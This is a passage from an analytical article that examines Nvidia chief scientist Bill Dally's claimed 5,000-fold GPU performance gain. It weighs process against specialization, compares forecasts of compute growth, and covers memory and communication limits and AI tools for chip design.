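| Video decoding on ASICs | 64 | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Graphics on GPUs | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | 510 | 1.7 |
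| AlexNet (image recognition) on FPGAs | 24 | up to 6 |
| VGG-16 (image recognition) on FPGAs | 9 | up to 6 |

The graphics result is awkward for Dally because it includes Nvidia's own GPUs. Between 65 nm and 16 nm, frame rates in games improved about as much as expected from the better hardware. The first designs on a new process tended to do worse, relative to their potential, than the last designs on the old one. By this measure, GPU architects had mostly kept performance in line with the extra transistors, which is difficult because each new chip is more complex.

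Neural networks were the exception, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed to the youth of the field. Engineers were still finding better ways to arrange the calculation, which was no longer true of video decoding. Even so, the fastest neural-network chips led because they used more of the FPGA's resources. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the returns to level off as the field matured, writing in a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that "optimization gains are non-recurring." In Bitcoin mining, most of the specialization return had come from moving to a new type of chip, from CPUs to GPUs and eventually to ASICs, and it had hardly grown since.

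The study did not test AI on GPUs, so it cannot directly refute Dally's figures, but a crude version of its method can be applied to them. The H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors as the K20X and a clock 2.4 times as fast, a combined hardware gain of 27 times. Dividing 1,015 by 27 leaves a specialization return of about 37, far higher than any in the table. Including the power limit would raise it further, because the H100 could not use all that hardware at once.

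Dally is therefore right that AI chips did not follow the pattern of graphics, but the warning about one-time gains is harder for him to dismiss. The factor of 37 includes the switch from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, the introduction of tensor cores and the doubling for sparsity, and a designer can make each of these changes only once.

The paper's projections have held up less well. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated that the performance of neural networks on FPGAs could still improve by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. They assumed that 5 nm would be the last process, but manufacturers have since moved on to 3 nm.

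### Specialized chips on older processes

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer, so a useful check is to look at comparisons in which the winning chip was made with the worse manufacturing process, because better transistors cannot explain those wins.

Darwin, Dally's genomics accelerator, is the most extreme example. Its main task is to line up two stretches of DNA and score how well they match. According to Dally's 2019 slides, one step of this task takes a 14 nm CPU 37 clock cycles and 81,000 picojoules. Darwin's specialized unit does it in one cycle with 3.1 picojoules, making it 26,000 times more energy-efficient even though it uses a much older 40 nm process. The difference comes from the CPU's overhead. An instruction uses about 250 picojoules, while the 16-bit addition it might carry out needs only 0.032. Darwin's unit spends most of its energy on memory and only 0.3 picojoules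 on logic.

No plausible improvement in transistors could close a 26,000-fold gap, so the example shows that specialization can matter far more than process when the alternative is a CPU. It is much weaker evidence about Nvidia's progress since 2012, because the K20X was already a GPU. Dally told his Singapore audience that fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 100 times as much energy on a CPU as on a GPU, so the K20X already avoided most of the waste that Darwin removed.

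Darwin's overall speedup of 15,000 also depended on more than the arithmetic. Its designers first switched to an algorithm better suited to hardware, which made the software 2.1 times slower. The alignment hardware then gave a speedup of 380, and changes to memory and scheduling multiplied that by 85.

*Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, is closer to Dally's subject. It asks how much a better process helps on whole AI programs, whose running time it divides into three parts:

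speedup = 1 / (m/s₁ + c/s₂ + d/s₃)

Here m, c and d are the shares of the older chip's running time spent on memory, arithmetic and other delays, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are their speedups. For a typical language model, the article sets c at 0.64 and d at 0.10, leaving 0.26 for memory. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many units fit on the chip and each can run about 2.2 times as fast. Memory speed stays the same because it does not depend on the chip's process. If the other delays shrink with the square root of the extra area, the whole program runs 2.9 times faster.

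This result resembles Dally's factor of 3 but does not support it, because the article measures complete programs and Dally measures peak arithmetic. For peak arithmetic, the article estimates that process contributed a factor of 14.5, even though going from 12 nm to 3 nm is a different and in some ways smaller step than going from 28 nm to 4 nm. In whole programs, faster arithmetic from tensor cores would run into the same memory limit, so a low figure for process there does not imply a high one for architecture.

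The article's table of scaling estimates is better evidence for Dally's reasoning. From 12 nm to 3 nm, a circuit's area shrinks about sevenfold, but its power falls only to 43%, a factor of 2.3. The comparison of the K20X and the H100 shows the same split between density and energy. The table also shows the cost of a transistor barely falling from 5 nm to 3 nm, so greater density no longer makes transistors much cheaper.

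For its second test, *Defying Moore* simulated an AI chip called Galileo on a 12 nm process. Galileo leaves out much of a GPU's general-purpose machinery and sends data to the arithmetic units before they request it. One version had about the same peak performance as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 in 498 mm², compared with about 840 mm² for the A100. It ran a standard set of AI benchmarks 2.5 times faster in inference and 2.2 times faster in training. The speedup came from keeping its arithmetic units busier, so it would not appear in Dally's peak figures.

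Nobody has built Galileo, and simulated chips avoid many of the problems of real ones. Nvidia's results also came from hardware and software that had to serve many other uses. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a specialized design can make up for an older process.

The H100 was harder to match. A 12 nm Galileo with the same peak performance would have been larger than the biggest die a factory can print. The version that fit could do only 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 756 trillion for the H100 model in the test. It was 1.4 times faster in inference but only 1.1 times faster in training, and it was slower than the H100 at training BERT, an early language model. The article attributes this to the H100's use of FP8, which Galileo could also adopt. The shortfall in peak performance, however, came from the process, because a 12 nm die had no room for more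 multipliers.

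## What the argument implies for forecasts of compute growth

Dally uses the 5,000-fold gain to explain part of how the supply of computation kept up with demand. His 2024 slides show the number of operations needed to train a leading model rising 10 million-fold in 12 years, or 3.8-fold a year. Better GPUs supplied a factor of 5,000 (about 2.0-fold a year), and running many of them together supplied the remaining factor of 2,000 (about 1.9-fold a year). A forecast based on chip improvements alone would therefore miss almost half of the doublings in training compute.

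Even this split overstates the chip's contribution to training, because the 5,000 figure is for inference in FP4 with sparsity. In training with a 16-bit format, each H100 performed about 1,000 trillion operations per second, roughly 250 times the K20X's speed. More GPUs and longer runs would then have to supply the remaining factor of about 40,000. Compute would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year from the chip and 2.4 a year from everything else.

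The slides also give a growth rate of 40-fold a year for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Six years at that rate would multiply training compute by 4 billion, far more than the whole 12-year increase, so the rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Running many GPUs together

In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally described three ways to divide the work of training. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs trains its own copy of the model on different data, and they exchange updates after every batch. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix into bands, so that four GPUs can each do a quarter of a multiplication and then combine their results. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of the model to different GPUs. Large training runs use all three.

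Every method requires the GPUs to exchange data, so fast connections matter as much as fast arithmetic. Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, each with links that carry 1.8 terabytes per second. The GPUs sit close enough together that electrical cables can carry 200 gigabits per second without the signal fading too much. Ethernet or a similar network connects the cabinets into systems of tens or sometimes hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia's switches can also add up results passing through them, which halves the traffic.

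Software determines how much of this hardware a model can use. Tuning made the H100 up to three times faster by using more of the chip's existing capacity. It can't push a chip past its peak performance, and each new generation needs tuning again. A forecaster should therefore treat tuning as a delay between a chip's release and its full use, rather than extrapolate the speedups as a separate trend.

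### Which trend to extend

Dally's 5,000-fold gain means GPU performance doubled slightly more than once a year. Another ten years at that rate would make GPUs about 1,200 times faster.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found much slower growth. They fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak FP16 performance without sparsity doubled every 1.43 years, and FP32 performance every 1.67 years. Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. FP16 performance grew 62% a year, close to the factor of 1.6 in the training calculation above.

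Most of the disagreement with Dally comes from number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law compares 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones. They call it "implausible" that formats can keep shrinking, so a trend that includes past reductions will overestimate future growth. Sparsity matters less, since including it would raise their FP16 growth rate from 62% to 73% a year.

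The study's trend also includes gains that Nvidia can't repeat. GPUs before 2016 had no FP16 hardware, so the study uses their FP32 speeds. Native FP16 and then tensor cores raised performance by roughly a factor of ten. The FP16 performance of each year's best GPU doubled every 1.32 years over 18 years, and removing that factor of ten would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.75 years. This correction is rough, but it suggests that even the slower estimates may be too fast for the next decade.

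Total processing performance (TPP) offers another way to remove the effect of shorter numbers. The US government uses it to decide which chips companies may export:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

The rules multiply a chip's speed without sparsity by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The K20X scores 3.94 × 32, or 126. The H100 scores 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, and its 16-bit speed gives the same score because it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H100's score is 127 times the K20X's, compared with a gain of 1,015 times on Dally's chart. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 in the difference and sparsity for a factor of 2. A 127-fold gain is about seven doublings in the ten years between the two chips, or one about every 1.4 years.

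TPP is the better guide to growth once number formats stop shrinking. It understates past progress, because a model that works equally well with shorter numbers does run faster.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, used TPP to measure performance per dollar. It found growth of about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The data cover only 12 quarters, so one new chip generation has a large effect on the trend.

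The table extends each trend by ten years.

| Trend | Doubling time, years | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dally: peak operations, shortest format, with sparsity | 1.0 | 1,200 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: FP16 without sparsity | 1.43 | 127 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: FP32 without sparsity | 1.67 | 63 |
| Epoch AI: TPP per dollar | 1.7 | 54 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: memory bandwidth | 3.4 | 8 |

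The growth estimate also depends on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that earlier work by Epoch AI, which covered 170 devices and treated tensor cores separately, found FP16 growth of only 36% a year. At that rate, performance would increase 22-fold in ten years. The higher figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues is more relevant to AI companies, which mostly buy Nvidia's data-centre chips and run their models on tensor cores.

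Performance per GPU is also a poor measure for anyone with a fixed budget, because newer GPUs cost more. According to Epoch AI, a GB300 has about 200 times the performance of a P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Recent growth in total computing capacity has come more from higher spending than from better chips. According to Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Together, these increases multiplied the computing power sold each quarter by about 40, which is annual growth of 3.8 times. That rate happens to match Dally's long-run figure for training, but higher spending accounted for four of the 5.3 doublings. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only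 as fast as performance per dollar.

### How many doublings are left

Dally's factors for the 12 years to 2024 add up to about 12 doublings. Number formats account for 5 of them, complex instructions for 3.6 and sparsity for 1, for a total of 9.6. Process improvements account for another 1.6, and the second die accounts for 1.

Most of the 9.6 will be hard to repeat, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned about gains from specialization in general. Little instruction overhead is left to remove, and few users get the full benefit of sparsity. Number formats can be halved only twice more, from four bits to two and then to one, which would make a chip four times faster if each halving doubled its speed.

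Dally accepts some of this. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he said that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step after FP4 would be harder than the move from FP32 to FP16. But he saw "room for a bunch of doublings". He said formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits", but declined to give details because they would appear in upcoming GPUs. He did not see one bit as a limit either, because arithmetic coding can compress data to less than one bit per symbol on average. That would reduce the data a chip has to store and move, but the chip would probably have to decode the numbers before multiplying them, so the saving in arithmetic is less clear.

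He also described logarithmic numbers, which store only a sign and an exponent. The exponent can be a fraction, so neighbouring values might differ by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The largest rounding error in this example is 9% throughout the range, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format. Multiplying two such numbers only requires adding their exponents. Adding the numbers is harder, because the chip must first convert them to ordinary form. Dally proposed sorting the products into a few groups by the fractional part of the exponent, adding up each group, and converting only the totals. When a sum has thousands of products, the conversion adds almost no work. He conceded that logarithmic numbers have had little commercial success, since floating point is almost as accurate and engineers already know it.

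In 2024, Dally expected a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and another factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient, specialized models. He gave no dates. Nvidia would reach the tenfold hardware gain in about four years at the pace of its 1,250-fold efficiency gain since 2012. If it took ten years, efficiency would double only every three years. Better processes might add to this, but his hardware estimate does not support another decade of gains like the last one.

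A small 5 nm test chip built by Nvidia's researchers provides some evidence that the factor of 10 is realistic. It did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt with half of one input set to zero, compared with about 20 trillion for the B200. However, the test chip reached that figure at its lowest voltage, where circuits run slowly, and it did not power the memory and links of a full GPU, so a large part of the nearly fivefold advantage could disappear in a product.

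The gains from better models have a stronger precedent. Dally cited GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat its predecessor VGG with about a tenth of the operations. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 reduced the arithmetic needed for attention and used only part of the network for each token. These savings let developers do more with the same hardware, so they belong in a forecast of AI capabilities. Including them in a forecast of compute would count operations that the hardware doesn't perform.

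An audience member in Singapore doubted that the next ten years could bring another 10 million-fold increase. Dally replied that if Nvidia kept doubling performance every GPU generation, "we'll still get there." His condition gives very different results depending on the length of a generation:

- One year per generation gives a factor of 1,024. More GPUs and longer runs would have to supply another 9,800.
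- Two years per generation gives a factor of 32, which leaves about 310,000.

Neither is plausible. Making a system of 100,000 GPUs 9,800 times larger would take almost a billion GPUs. At the 1,100 watts that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for the B300, they would draw over a terawatt. Longer runs could reduce the number of GPUs needed, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

A doubling per generation would also be a slowdown. Nvidia introduced seven generations in the 12 years after Kepler, or one every 1.7 years, and by Dally's count performance grew an average of 3.4 times per generation. Doubling at the same intervals would make GPUs 57 times faster in ten years. Dally's optimistic condition therefore implies about the same growth as the FP32 and price-performance trends, and far less than his own chart does.

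### Memory and communication

Peak arithmetic is an even less reliable guide to the speed of a single AI agent. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can write for one user, which matters more for reasoning models and agents because they may write long intermediate text before answering. If the trends Del Sozzo and colleagues found continued for ten years, a GPU could do about 17 times as many FP16 operations per byte it reads as it can today, but much of that capacity would go unused while the model wrote.

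In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said that Blackwell systems reach about 250 tokens per second per user, and that Nvidia hoped for 2,500 to 5,000. If this speed grew only as fast as memory bandwidth, reaching 2,500 would take nine to eleven years. Engineers can increase the speed sooner by spreading a model over more GPUs, so that each reads a smaller share of the weights. But the GPUs must then exchange results many times per token, and communication delay becomes the next limit.

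Dally discussed that limit with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* quotes him as saying that in systems designed for quick responses, "the bulk of the delay is communication." Nvidia was experimenting with simpler routers that would carry 200 gigabits per second instead of 400. The slower links would need less signal processing and error correction, and Dally wanted to cut each router's delay to below 50 nanoseconds. He thought this could let fairly large models generate 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second.

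Moving data also uses most of the energy. Dally said that a multiplication and addition in NVFP4 takes about 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), while fetching the numbers from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much. Most of that energy goes to moving the bits from the memory cells to the GPU. Stacking memory directly on top of the GPU would shorten the distance, and Dally expected this to give ten times the bandwidth for the same power. An improvement of that size would equal more than a decade of growth at the average rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, but it would barely show up in a forecast based on peak operations.

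### AI that designs chips

All these forecasts assume that people will keep designing chips at about the current rate. According to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. AI that did much of this work could shorten the time between generations or let Nvidia try more designs for each one.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* describes the clearest saving so far. Whenever Nvidia adopts a new process, it has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits that engineers assemble into a chip. Eight engineers used to spend about ten months on this, and an AI system now does it overnight on one GPU. But this saves less than seven of the 3,000 person-years, or about 0.2%, and only when Nvidia changes process.

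AI has also improved the circuits themselves. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that a 64-bit adder designed by Nvidia's PrefixRL system takes up 25% less area than one made with standard design software. This is an architectural gain achieved without a better manufacturing process, but it is small compared with a doubling and applies only to some of the circuits on a chip.

The longest stage is verification, in which engineers check that a design works before manufacturing it. Dally called it the "really long pole" and said that his researchers were looking for ways to speed it up with AI. In March he still thought AI was a long way from designing a GPU on its own. The next month, a start-up described an AI system that had designed a complete CPU from a 219-word specification. The CPU worked in simulation and was about as powerful as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

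By July, Nvidia was selling AI tools for chip design. NVIDIA (2026) announced new software for building engineering agents and said that its Nemotron 3 Ultra model led all open models on a hardware coding benchmark. Its partners reported large gains on individual tasks. Siemens, for instance, said that its agents measured the behavior of a standard cell library more than ten times faster. Nvidia also reported that its Vera CPU ran selected verification and simulation software up to 1.5 times as fast. Burt (2026), in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*, says the comparison was with AMD's server processors. Nvidia said it was using Vera to design its next CPUs and GPUs.

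Speeding up one task shortens the whole project by a much smaller proportion. If verification runs took up half of the design time, making them 1.5 times faster would save a sixth of the total. Nvidia's July figures cover individual tasks, so they do not show how much sooner the next GPU will be ready.

AI could still have a large effect on forecasts. If it cut the time between generations from 1.7 years to one, and each generation still doubled performance, the ten-year gain would rise from 57-fold to 1,024-fold. Nvidia's architects, or their AI systems, would have to find ten doublings in ten years, and Dally's 2024 estimate for hardware covers only 3.3 of them.
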